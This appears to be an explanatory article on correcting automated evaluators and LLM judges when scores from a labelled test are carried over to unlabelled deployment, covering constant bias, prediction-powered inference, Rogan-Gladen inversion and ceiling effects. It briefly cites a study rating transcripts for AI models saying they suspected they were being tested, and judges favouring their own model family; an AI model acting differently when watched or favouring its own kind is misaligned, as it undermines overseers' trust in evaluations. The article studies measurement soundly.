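# Carrying an Automated Evaluator's Bias from Test Conditions to Deployment

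## Why a score alone does not reveal the truth in deployment

An automated evaluator is a system that scores another system's outputs without a person having to read each one. It may be a set of program tests that a piece of code must pass, a trained classifier that flags harmful text, or a large language model that receives an answer with a marking instruction and returns a verdict, known as "LLM-as-a-judge". In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) list the forms the verdict can take: a score on a scale such as 1 to 10, a yes or no, a preference between two answers, or a pick from several options. People use these judges as graders and verifiers, and to supply the reward signal when training other models. They do so mainly because expert readers are expensive, but also because older automatic measures that count overlapping words do badly on tasks such as story writing.

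Evaluators make mistakes, and finding them requires checking scores against reference labels. A reference label is the judgement that counts as the truth about an output. It usually comes from human experts, sometimes from an answer key. Under test conditions, the same outputs have both scores and reference labels. In deployment, the evaluator scores live outputs, most of which have no reference label. The problem is how to use the mistakes measured under test conditions to estimate true quality in deployment.

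Reference labels can also be flawed. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) gives the example of SummEval, a popular collection of human-rated summaries. Its annotators compared five summaries at a time on a scale of 1 to 5, while later studies that checked language models against those ratings used other scales and other definitions of "fluency". Most work on correcting evaluators sets these problems aside. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2026), for instance, assumes that human annotators agree or that some fixed procedure settles their disagreements. An evaluator's "error" is therefore always measured against a particular set of labels, and is only as meaningful as those labels.

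Labels are scarce in deployment partly because they cost money, but relying on the evaluator can also stop a team from collecting them. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, considers a product team that releases a change whenever the automatic score improves enough and runs a live experiment only in doubtful cases, so it observes real outcomes only for those cases. If large improvements in the score stopped producing better outcomes, the remaining experiments could look exactly as before.

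### Random error and systematic error

Random errors vary in direction, so they cancel out over many cases and the average stabilizes. For example, a judge model may pass an answer on one run and fail it on the next, or a sample may contain a few more easy answers than usual. Systematic error pushes scores in the same direction each time, so a judge biased toward long answers will keep overrating them however many cases are averaged. Chehbouni and colleagues connect random error with a measure's reliability (whether repeating it gives the same result) and systematic error with its validity (whether the scores reflect what they are supposed to reflect).

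Collecting more cases reduces only random error, so, as Schultzberg notes, an estimate from a biased judge becomes more precise but stays just as biased.

Evaluator bias is the evaluator's score minus the reference label, averaged over a stated population. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) measures it. The researchers rated 65 transcripts by hand for signs that an AI model had said it suspected it was being tested, then compared their ratings with a judge model's. When the judge scored about forty qualities in a single call, its ratings averaged 1.0 point too low on a scale of 1 to 10. The exact figure could change with a larger sample, but running the judge on thousands more transcripts would not remove this kind of bias.

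According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rule-of-thumb repairs, such as averaging over several prompts, without explicitly accounting for how often the judge is wrong.

### How error rates produce a mean score

The arithmetic is simplest for an evaluator that only passes or fails each output. Let S be the score, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let Y be the reference label, 1 for a truly good output and 0 for a bad one. The mean score, p, is the share of outputs that pass. The true mean, θ, is the share that are truly good, also called the base rate.

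Two probabilities describe the evaluator's mistakes. Sensitivity is the probability that it passes a truly good output, and specificity is the probability that it fails a truly bad one. We need both because an evaluator that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0, and a mean score of 1 however bad the outputs are. Youden's J combines them as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect evaluator has a J of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has a J of 0.

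Suppose a company has an assistant that answers customers' questions. Experts label 1,000 of its answers and find 600 good, so θ is 0.60. An automated evaluator with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70 scores the same answers. (Take the figures as exact; sampling noise is a separate matter.)

| | Evaluator passes | Evaluator fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Truly bad | 120 | 280 | 400 |
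| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

The passes come from two places. Good answers that the evaluator rightly passes make up a share θ × sensitivity of the whole. Bad answers that it wrongly passes make up a share (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity). The mean score is their sum:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

With the company's numbers, p = 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66. The true rate is 0.60, so the bias is +0.06. In 1,000 answers, the evaluator wrongly passes 120 bad ones and wrongly fails 60 good ones. The bias is small despite these 180 errors because most of them cancel in the average.

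Collecting the terms in θ gives the same equation in a form that Lee and colleagues use:

p = (1 − specificity) + J × θ

Here J is 0.60, so a rise of ten points in true quality lifts the mean score by only six. Because the evaluator compresses differences, its bias depends on how good the outputs are. Lee and colleagues illustrate, with the same error rates, that the mean score is too high when θ is below 0.75 and too low when θ is above it. The bias would be +0.30 if every output were bad and −0.10 if every output were good. Bias therefore depends on both the evaluator and the population it scores, so a figure like "+0.06" means little unless we know which population it was measured on.

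### One equation, two unknowns

Now the assistant goes live. The evaluator scores the live answers, no expert reads them, and the mean score is 0.48. Let the subscript T mark quantities under test conditions and D those in deployment, so that p_T = 0.66 and p_D = 0.48. From the definition of bias it follows that

θ_D = p_D − (bias in deployment)

The company can see p_D. It can see neither of the other two terms, and one equation does not settle two unknowns.

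Very different conditions can produce the same mean score of 0.48. Quality may have collapsed, so that only 20% of the live answers are good, while the evaluator now has sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.60. The mean score is then 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.48. Or quality may not have changed, with θ_D still at 0.60, while the evaluator has become stricter, with sensitivity 0.70 and specificity 0.85. The mean score is then 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.48. Only the first case is an emergency for the company, but the scores cannot distinguish it from the second, because a set of passes and fails contains no information about the overall rate beyond the share of passes.

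Scoring more live answers does not help either. Going from 1,000 answers to 100,000 reduces the chance error in the mean score from about three percentage points either way to about a third of a point. But however precisely the company measured p_D, both explanations would still be consistent with it.

Statisticians and economists have a name for this kind of difficulty. Estimation is the business of getting close to a quantity from a limited sample. Identification is the prior question of whether unlimited data would reveal the quantity at all. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, put it as the difference between "how" one learns from data and "what" one can learn, and trace the separation to the economist Tjalling Koopmans in 1949. In their formal definition, one takes every state of the world that the assumptions allow and that would produce the data at hand.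 If the quantity has the same value in all of them, the data identify it. The company's θ_D fails this test, since it is 0.20 in one admissible state and 0.60 in another. (The full collection of admissible values is the identified set, which can be narrow enough to be useful even when it holds more than one value.)

*Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) points out that identification must come before estimation, because if complete knowledge of the observable data would not fix a quantity, no formula applied to a sample can approximate it. Manski (2026) adds in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that identification is often the larger problem. A margin of error around 0.48 covers only estimation, so a reader who takes it for a margin around θ_D will be far too confident.

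### What can change between test and deployment

The company could correct the score by subtracting 0.06 if deployment conditions matched those of the test, but at least four things can differ between the two.

The mix of tasks can change between testing and deployment, and a judge's bias can vary by task. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge the reasoning that a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, wrote for multiple-choice exam questions, with the final answer letter removed. In mathematics, the judge passed 78% of responses, and 74% of all responses were correct. In biology it passed 70%, while 77% were correct, and in law it passed 72%, while only 33% were correct. The bias therefore ranged from about −7 to +39 percentage points, even though the judge, its instructions and the graded model stayed the same. Some of that may come from a mismatch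 in the task, since the judge had to assess the reasoning while the reference label recorded only the final answer. A test made up mostly of mathematics would be a poor guide to the judge's bias in a deployment full of legal questions.

The base rate can change too, even when the tasks and the evaluator stay the same. Lee and colleagues observe that people often assemble a labelled set once, in advance, and sometimes specifically to study the evaluator's mistakes. Live data, by contrast, arrive in batches that each have their own true accuracy. If the company's evaluator kept the same sensitivity and specificity, its bias would fall from +0.30 to −0.10 as θ rose from 0 to 1.

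Teams often replace the model being evaluated, and an evaluator may judge the new model's responses differently from the old one's. On the biology questions, Fiedler found that Mistral Large passed 99% of the correct responses from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 75% of those from Gemma 3. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, which made it close to useless for evaluating Gemma.

Finally, the evaluator may be updated to a new version. There is little direct evidence on the effect of this. The closest comes from *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, which used 65 transcripts, kept the judge model and rubric wording fixed, and changed only whether the judge scored all the qualities in one call or one quality per call. With Claude Opus 5 as the judge, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.763 to 0.815. If such a small change in setup alters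 the agreement with human ratings, a new underlying model could plausibly alter it more.

Several of these changes can happen at once, and research on them is at an early stage. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare correction methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, but leave changes in response style and in the base rate to future work.

### What a stability assumption does

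The live scores supply one equation, so the other must come from outside them. A stability assumption provides it by stating that some quantity linking scores to truth has the same value in deployment as under test conditions. One measures that quantity under test conditions, where labels exist, and uses it with the live scores to solve for θ_D. The three main candidates for this quantity are the average of score minus truth (constant bias), the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity (constant error rates), and the share of truly good outputs among the passes and among the fails (constant score meaning).

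These are three different claims, and one can hold while the others fail, even though they may all sound like the idea that the evaluator has not changed. The live scores cannot confirm any of them, because each concerns the relation between scores and labels, and in deployment the labels are missing. The information has to come from elsewhere, and *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) treats outside calibration, meaning separately validated limits on how often the judge errs, as the source of identification.

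Manski explains that weak assumptions are widely accepted but tend to yield ranges, while strong assumptions yield a single number that people may reasonably dispute. He uses the term "wishful extrapolation" for relying on untenable assumptions to extend a finding beyond the setting where it was established. A company that wants one figure for its live assistant has to make some strong assumption, so it should know which one.

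In testing, 0.60 of the answers were truly good, and the evaluator had a mean score of 0.66, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. In deployment, its mean score is 0.48. What share of the answers in deployment is truly good?

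## Constant bias: subtracting the error measured in the test

The simplest answer assumes constant bias, meaning that the mean of S − Y is the same in deployment as in the test. Under test conditions that mean is p_T − θ_T, so the company can subtract it from the live score:

θ_D = p_D − (p_T − θ_T)

With the company's numbers, this is 0.48 − (0.66 − 0.60) = 0.42. If the assumption holds, 42% of the live answers are good.

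Rearranging the terms gives θ_D − θ_T = p_D − p_T. The mean score fell by 18 percentage points between test and deployment, so true quality must also have fallen by exactly 18 points. The numbers of wrong passes and wrong fails can change as long as the difference between them stays the same. In the test, the evaluator wrongly passed 120 answers in 1,000 and wrongly failed 60, a difference of 60. Constant bias would still hold if the deployment figures were 200 and 140, or 60 and 0.

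### Prediction-powered inference

In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) make the same subtraction the core of their method for combining a small labelled sample with a large unlabelled one. To estimate a mean, they average the scores over the N unlabelled cases, then subtract the average of score minus label over the n labelled cases. They call the subtracted term the rectifier and note that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator.

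The formula works for any evaluator when both samples are random draws from the population of interest. With enough data, the first average approaches the mean of S, and the second approaches the mean of S minus the mean of Y. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the mean of Y. This requires no model of the evaluator's mistakes, only that the evaluator was not fitted to the same labelled cases. An evaluator that passed every answer would have a mean score of 1 and a measured bias of 1 − θ, and the subtraction would still give θ.

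A better evaluator makes the estimate more precise. The 95% interval extends on either side of the estimate by

1.96 × √(variance of (S − Y) / n + variance of S / N)

When N is very large, only the first term matters. In the company's test data, the variance of S − Y is about 0.176, while the variance of Y alone is 0.24. If live answers had the same error pattern and the company labelled 1,000 of them at random, its margin would be about 2.6 points either way, compared with 3.0 points from the labels alone. The company could therefore match the labels-only margin with about a quarter fewer labels. Better predictors save more labels. To show that over a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 labelled images with an image classifier's help and 449 without it. With a bad enough evaluator, S − Y varies more than Y does, and using the scores makes the estimate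 worse. The tuned variant PPI++ addresses this problem by giving the scores less weight.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) illustrates the benefit for language model judges with a comparison of four conditions that do not really differ, each with 30 human ratings. Without correction, the analysis of the judge's scores reported a false difference every time. With the prediction-powered correction, the overall test reported a false difference in 15 of 300 runs, the 5% it allows by design. The judge's scores also made the 30 human ratings about as informative as 47.

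These results require labels from the population whose mean is being estimated, but the company's labels come from the test. The company can still take the mean of S in deployment from its live scores and subtract the mean of S − Y under test conditions, taken from its labelled sample. The difference equals θ_D only if the bias is the same in the test and in deployment. The formula is the same as before, but its justification is now this assumption instead of random sampling.

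Angelopoulos and colleagues treat a change of population as a separate problem. In one application, they counted plankton in images from 2014 using labels from 2013, and plankton made up a different share of the images in the two years. They used a method that assumes the classifier's error rates stayed the same, rather than carrying over the average error from 2013. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan et al., 2026) addresses human ratings from a biased sample. One way its method can produce a valid estimate is by using a good enough model to reweight that sample towards the target.

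### When a constant error is plausible

Assuming a constant bias makes sense for a grader that is lenient by a fixed amount, when scores stay away from both ends of the scale. Suppose an essay marker adds about 40 points to every mark on a 1,000-point scale. If the essays deserve between 300 and 800, the marker can add the full 40 points to any of them, so the average error would be the same for a stronger or weaker batch.

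Language models differ greatly in leniency. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had twelve model judges mark essays, including some from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. The choice of judge affected overall severity most, with a gap of 219 points between the harshest judge and the most lenient. The judges' correlations still all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding a constant to every score does not change a correlation. However, a large average shift does not show that a judge shifts the scores of weak and strong essays by the same amount.

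A more direct test is to learn the shift from some cases and apply it to others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this separately for each marking criterion, leaving out the case being corrected. Before the shift, judges fell furthest short of human agreement on the criteria where their scores differed most from human scores. In one analysis, the rank correlation between this shortfall and the difference in scores was 0.90 before the shift and 0.17 after it. Shifting scores by a single number per criterion therefore removed much of the disagreement, though the cases used to learn the shift came from the same collection as those it corrected.

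According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), two judges' scores can differ because the judges attach different numbers to the same assessment, or because they assess the work differently. A fixed shift describes the first case more naturally than the second, but it's impossible to tell from the scores alone which has happened.

### Why it fails for pass/fail scores

A pass/fail evaluator can err in only one direction on any given answer. It can overrate a bad answer or underrate a good one, but it has no way to be slightly too generous to both. The bias is therefore the share of wrong passes minus the share of wrong fails:

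bias = (1 − specificity)(1 − θ) − (1 − sensitivity)θ

For the company's evaluator, the bias is 0.30 − 0.40θ. This equals the measured +0.06 at θ = 0.60 and changes sign at θ = 0.75, where wrong passes and wrong fails are equally common.

The coefficient on θ is Youden's J minus 1. If the error rates stay the same, the bias therefore stays constant only if the base rate does not change or J is 1, which means the evaluator makes no mistakes.

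The company's estimate of 0.42 can be right only if the evaluator's error rates changed after the test. If 42% of the live answers were good and the evaluator still had sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70, its mean score would be 0.42 × 0.90 + 0.58 × 0.30 = 0.552, but the company observed 0.48. Sensitivity might have fallen to about 0.73, for example, or specificity might have risen to about 0.82. Such changes are possible, but it is hard to see why they would keep the net bias at exactly +0.06.

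If the error rates did stay the same, the subtraction understates the change in quality. With J at 0.60, the corrected figure would show only six tenths of any improvement or decline, though the direction would still be right. The correction is harmless when the base rate has barely moved and most misleading after a collapse in quality, when the company most needs an accurate figure.

### Ceilings and floors on rating scales

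Scales with more than two levels reduce this problem but do not remove it. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) had model judges rate answers from 1 to 5 on a benchmark where the correct answers were known. Correct answers averaged 3.91 and incorrect ones 2.32. If a correct answer deserves a 5 and an incorrect one a 1, the judges were 1.09 points too harsh on correct answers and 1.32 too generous to incorrect ones. Their average bias would switch from generous to harsh once about 55% of the answers were correct. Giving the judges the correct answer moved the averages to 4.90 and 1.60. The average bias would then vary by 0.70 points as the share of correct answers went from 0% to 100%, compared with 2.41 points when the judges did not have the correct answer.

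A judge's average bias can change between the test and deployment even if it follows the same rule in both, because the rating scale has a maximum. Suppose a judge adds one point to every true rating but cannot go above 5. In the test, the true ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are equally common and average 3.0. The judge gives 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, which average 3.8, so its bias is +0.8. In deployment the outputs are better. Half have a true rating of 4 and half a 5, for an average of 4.5, and the judge gives all of them a 5. Subtracting the test bias of 0.8 gives 4.2, which is 0.3 too low.

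An auditor who compared the two biases, +0.8 and +0.5, might conclude that the judge had become stricter or was penalizing something about the newer outputs. Economists call this comparison a difference in differences. In *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* (2025), Lee and Lee describe its use on limited outcomes as problematic. For binary or fractional outcomes, they recommend logit-type models, which work with odds and so account for the ends of the scale.

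Real judges do often score near the ends of their scales. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that model judges' ratings bunch near the top and often tie. In *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether chatbots encourage users to treat them as companions, one of the two judges rarely gave a 0, the lowest score. That judge's average exceeded the other's by 0.92 points on the control conversations but by only 0.66 over all turns, so no single constant could convert one judge's scores into the other's. The study's main results were differences between treatment and control, and raising the control scores shrank or reversed them. One judge found a negative effect in 1 of 24 comparisons and the other in 8 of 24, though both ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order.

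A ceiling is only one possible explanation for an uneven error. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined whether a ceiling could explain why judges' scores dropped after they saw an earlier score. At first, the drop looked larger near the top of the scale, but scores away from the ceiling also fell by about 0.23 points on average. The paper concludes that being near the ceiling was not enough to explain the drop.

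### Separating a constant error from an uneven one

With scores and labels for several kinds of output, one can examine how much of a grader's error is constant. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, do this with regression. For ratings from 1 to 10, they suppose that each rating reflects a position φ on a hidden continuous scale, which cutpoints divide into the ten possible scores. The simplest model is

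φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader

where "grader" is +1 for the automated evaluator and −1 for the human. The gap between them is 2β₁, the same for every output. Dubois and colleagues then add a term for the model that wrote the answer, so that one analysis compares both the graders and the models. A further set of terms, called interactions, gives each combination of grader and model its own coefficient. These allow a grader to be lenient to one model and harsh to another. They build similar terms for combinations of grader and question.

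Interactions matter because they make the average bias depend on the mix of outputs. Suppose an evaluator overrates short answers by 0.2 points and long ones by 1.0. With equal numbers of each in the test, its average bias is +0.6. If 90% of live answers are long, the bias rises to +0.92, and subtracting 0.6 leaves an error of 0.32. If an interaction of this kind is real, the evaluator's bias is not constant, and the subtraction can work only if the mix stays the same or the changes happen to cancel.

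Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated data. In one example, the graders agree so poorly that the usual agreement statistic is negative. Agreement rises substantially once the analysis removes each grader's constant shift, so most of the disagreement came from differences in leniency. The example shows what the method can detect, but because the data are artificial, it doesn't show how real evaluators behave. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fits a different statistical model to real judgements from six language model judges and formally tests for several kinds of gap between them and humans.

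Studies of real graders have found uneven errors. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four model families favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a model judge and a human rated code recovered from compiled software, before and after another model tidied it. Both preferred the tidied code in at least 18 of 20 pairs, but the gap between the judge's ratings was 2.8 times as large as the human's, almost entirely because the two disagreed about the untidied code. A constant offset in the judge's ratings would not have changed the gap. With one human rater and 20 pairs, the study cannot show which of the two was wrong.

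*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compared reviews of the same scientific papers written with and without a language model's help. The assisted reviews gave scores 0.340 points higher than the unassisted ones when the paper was also written with a model's help, and 0.244 points higher when it was not. The difference of 0.096 has a p-value of 0.058, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. This does not establish that the leniency was constant, because the test could have missed a small interaction. A significant difference would not prove favouritism either, because if the assisted papers were weaker on average, reviewers who were more generous to weak papers in general would produce the same pattern.

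The choice of scale also complicates the test. The subtraction is done in points of score, but the coefficients in *Skewed Score* are on the hidden scale. For a pass/fail grader, a constant shift of 1 on that scale would raise a 50% pass rate to 73% but a 95% pass rate only to 98%. The regression would find no interaction, even though the bias is 23 points in one case and 3 in the other. Conversely, a bias that is equal in points at two levels of quality can require an interaction on the hidden scale. Dubois and colleagues recommend simulating scores from the fitted model to see what a coefficient means in practice. Those simulated scores are also needed to judge whether the bias is constant in points. Even then, the regression can estimate interactions only for the kinds of output that have labels, so it cannot rule out a different error on a kind that first appears in deployment.

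## Constant error rates: inverting the evaluator's mistakes

Error rates are constant when the distribution of S given Y is the same in deployment as under test conditions. For a pass/fail evaluator, this means that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The company's evaluator still passes 90% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones, but the proportion of good answers may change.

The equation for the mean score, p_D = (1 − specificity) + J × θ_D, then has only one unknown. Solving for it gives

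θ_D = (p_D + specificity − 1) / J

With the company's numbers, this is (0.48 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.30. So 30% of the live answers are good, compared with 42% assuming constant bias. Because J is 0.60, the 18-point fall in the mean score corresponds to a 30-point fall in the share of good answers.

The formula comes from medicine, where the output is a patient and the evaluator is a screening test. Rogan and Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which shows that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the formula fails when J is 0. Good and bad cases then test positive equally often, so the mean score is the same at every base rate and the formula divides by zero. The formula still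 works when J is negative, because the mean score still changes with the base rate.

Researchers already use the correction with language model judges. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, with an estimated sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8%. At those rates, the correction lowers a raw match rate of 5% to about 2% but barely changes a raw rate of 20%, because false matches and missed matches nearly cancel at that level. Pairs that included a human reviewer had raw rates of about 5% to 8%, so the correction mattered most for them, though it did not change the study's main conclusions.

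### Why a changed base rate does no harm

Sensitivity is a rate among good answers only, and specificity a rate among bad ones. Adding more bad answers to the live traffic changes neither. If the assumption holds, 1,000 live answers look like this:

| | Evaluator passes | Evaluator fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Truly bad | 210 | 490 | 700 |
| Total | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

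The bias has tripled, from +0.06 to +0.18, and the inversion allows for it.

Lee and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that people normally use the same judge and prompt on both sets of data. The prompt does matter, since *LLM Judges as Raters* found in an exploratory analysis that changing the rubric for the same essays shifted the judges' severity by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations, depending on the judge. A fixed judge and prompt guarantee that the same answer gets the same treatment, but the good answers in deployment may still differ from those in the test.

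### Mean scores that the assumption rules out

The company's evaluator would pass 30% of live answers if all of them were bad and 90% if all of them were good. If these error rates hold in deployment, the mean live score must fall between 0.30 and 0.90, apart from sampling noise. A live mean of 0.24 would give θ_D = −0.10, so the company would know, without reading any live answers, that its error rates were wrong for deployment.

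Edwards and colleagues say such a clash may arise because the beliefs behind the error rates were mistaken or because the validation data do not transfer to the population under study. The assumption of constant bias is much harder to contradict, since in the company's case only a mean score below 0.06 would do so.

The code that Lee and colleagues supply can hide the warning because it sets any estimate below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. A company that ran it on a mean score of 0.24 would get an estimate of 0, meaning that none of its answers were good. The estimate is worth checking before the code truncates it.

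A mean score inside the range does not confirm the assumption of constant error rates. A stricter evaluator could also give a mean of 0.48 with quality unchanged at 0.60, and the formula's estimate of 0.30 would then be half the true figure.

### Scales with more than two grades

When a judge gives one of several grades, a confusion matrix replaces the two error rates. This table contains the probability of each grade at each true level of quality, and inverting it recovers the distribution of true grades. Lee and colleagues simulated this for 1,000 papers on a six-point scale from Strong Reject to Strong Accept, with a judge that favoured the middle grades and 200 labelled cases. The true number of Weak Accepts was 250, compared with 312 from the raw scores and 264 after correction. The correction also raised the estimate's standard error from 2.4 papers to 11.8, partly because a six-grade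 table has 30 free error rates, while a pass/fail table has two.

A ceiling on the scale is part of the table, so it does not violate the assumption, but it can still prevent the inversion from working. The judge that adds one point to every rating, up to a maximum of 5, gives a 5 to outputs that deserve either a 4 or a 5. If all its live scores are 5, the assumption implies only that the true average is between 4 and 5, and no amount of data will narrow that range.

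### What the correction costs in precision

The corrected estimate inherits chance error from three places: the live scores, the measured specificity and the measured sensitivity. With N live outputs, m₀ labelled bad outputs and m₁ labelled good ones, its approximate variance is

[ p_D(1 − p_D)/N + (1 − θ_D)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ_D² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / J²

Dividing by J converts differences between scores back into differences in true quality, but it also multiplies the noise by 1/J, and so the variance by 1/J². The table shows the effect on a mean score of 0.48 from 1,000 live answers, ignoring uncertainty in the error rates.

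| J | Variance multiplied by | 95% margin, in points either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 31 |

Low values of J occur in practice. For Mistral Large marking Gemma 3's biology answers, Fiedler reports a J of 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25. The interval includes 0, where no correction exists. Fiedler also cites a 2003 result by Greiner that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw score, so a company with a weak evaluator and few labels may do better to leave the score uncorrected and say that it is biased.

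More live scores shrink only the first term. With 600 good and 400 bad test answers and 1,000 live ones, the company's estimate of 30% has a margin of about 7.5 points either way. With unlimited live answers, the margin would still be 5.4 points. If experts instead labelled 1,000 live answers and ignored the evaluator, the margin would be 2.8 points, with no assumptions about error rates. The company would need about 3,600 labelled test answers in the same mix to match that margin by correction. However, the correction can reuse one set of test labels for every later batch, as long as the error rates hold.

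The accuracy of the estimate also depends on which answers are labelled. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty in the company's estimate comes from specificity, because most live answers are bad and the evaluator is less reliable on those. Labelling about 3.6 bad answers for every good one would give a margin of 4.2 points with the same 1,000 labels. Lee and colleagues suggest choosing the split with a small pilot of, for instance, ten good and ten bad cases. Looking for bad answers only among those the evaluator failed would inflate the measured specificity, because the bad answers it wrongly passes would never enter the sample.

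A medical example from Edwards and colleagues shows how much a corrected estimate can depend on a few labels. Among 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study, 12 (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test was positive for 208 of 221 people with HIV and negative for 31 of 32 people without it. The corrected estimate of HIV prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, and about four fifths of the variance came from the 32 people without HIV. The estimate would have been nearly 6% if none of them had tested positive, and below zero if two had.

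Prediction-powered inference is usually a better choice than inverting error rates when the labels come from the same population as the live scores. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* found PPI++, a tuned variant of this method, more precise than the Rogan-Gladen formula for pass/fail scores. The case for inverting error rates applies when the base rate has changed.

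### How well it works in experiments

Lee and colleagues first tested the correction on simulated data, with the same sensitivity and specificity as the company's evaluator. They set the true share of good outputs at 21 values from 0 to 1, drew 1,000 unlabelled and 200 labelled cases for each, and repeated this 10,000 times. A 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true share, except near the few values where false positives and false negatives cancel. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time across the whole range.

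A second simulation changed the base rate. The share of good outputs stayed at 0.50 in the unlabelled data and ranged from 0.25 to 0.75 in the labelled data, while the judge's error rates were the same in both. The Rogan-Gladen estimate remained unbiased across this range, but the four alternatives tested did not. Subtracting a constant bias, for example, gives 0.40 at one end of the range and 0.60 at the other. These results follow algebraically from equal error rates, which the simulation assumed, so they don't show whether real judges' error rates stay the same.

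For real judgements, they used Chatbot Arena, a site where users see two anonymous models' responses and vote for the better one. They estimated the win rates of six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and the human votes as reference labels. In each of 100 trials, they split the data at random, used a tenth to measure the judge's error rates, and corrected its scores on the rest. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were wide, at roughly 9 to 13 points either way.

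Because the split was random, the labelled tenth and the remaining nine tenths came from the same population. The judge's error rates, its average bias and the meaning of its scores therefore had to match across the two parts, apart from chance. The experiment checks that the correction and its intervals work when the assumption is true. It provides no evidence that error rates measured on one population carry over to another, which the company needs to know.

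Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge with unlimited scores gives a lower-variance estimate than using the same human labels directly on the cases of interest. If a judge's sensitivity equals its specificity, both must be above about 0.85 for there to be any base rate at which the judge does better. At 0.90, it does better when between about 17% and 83% of outputs are good. They checked seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Arena comparisons involving the model Alpaca-13B, and none was accurate enough to beat human-only labelling. The result depended on the task, since GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough when estimating GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

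Noise in the correction can also worsen a ranking that was nearly right. When Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge and 10% of the data for calibration, the raw scores put the six Arena models in exactly the human order in 86% of trials, but the corrected scores did so in only 46%. With 40% of the data used for calibration, the corrected scores matched the human order in 75% of trials and the raw scores in 61%. For two judges with worse raw rankings, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, correction helped even with 10%.

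### When error rates depend on the cases

Sensitivity and specificity are averages over outputs, and they stay constant only if the evaluator treats all good outputs alike and all bad outputs alike, or if the mix within each group does not change. In medicine, this problem is called the spectrum effect. A test detects advanced disease more easily than early disease, so the same test's sensitivity looks higher in a hospital full of severe cases than in a general clinic.

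Suppose the company's evaluator fails 90% of answers with blatant mistakes but only 50% of answers with subtle ones. If the bad test answers were split evenly between the two kinds, its specificity in testing was the measured 0.70. If 70% of the bad live answers contain subtle mistakes, its specificity in deployment is 0.62 and J falls to 0.52. With the same mean score of 0.48, 19% of live answers are good, but the formula with the old rates gives 30%.

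Such changes also distort the estimate more when the evaluator is weak. An error of one point in the assumed specificity shifts the estimate by about (1 − θ_D)/J points, which is 1.2 points for the company's evaluator but nearly 8 for one with a J of 0.09. More test labels would not reduce this error.

Real judges' error rates vary a good deal by subject. When Fiedler had Gemma 4 31B mark the reasoning of the smaller Gemma 3 12B, J was 0.64 in mathematics and 0.18 in biology, with 95% intervals that did not overlap. A one-point change in the pass rate corresponds to a change of about 1.6 points in true accuracy in the first subject and 5.5 in the second. (The rates also differ by the system being graded, which matters most in comparisons.)

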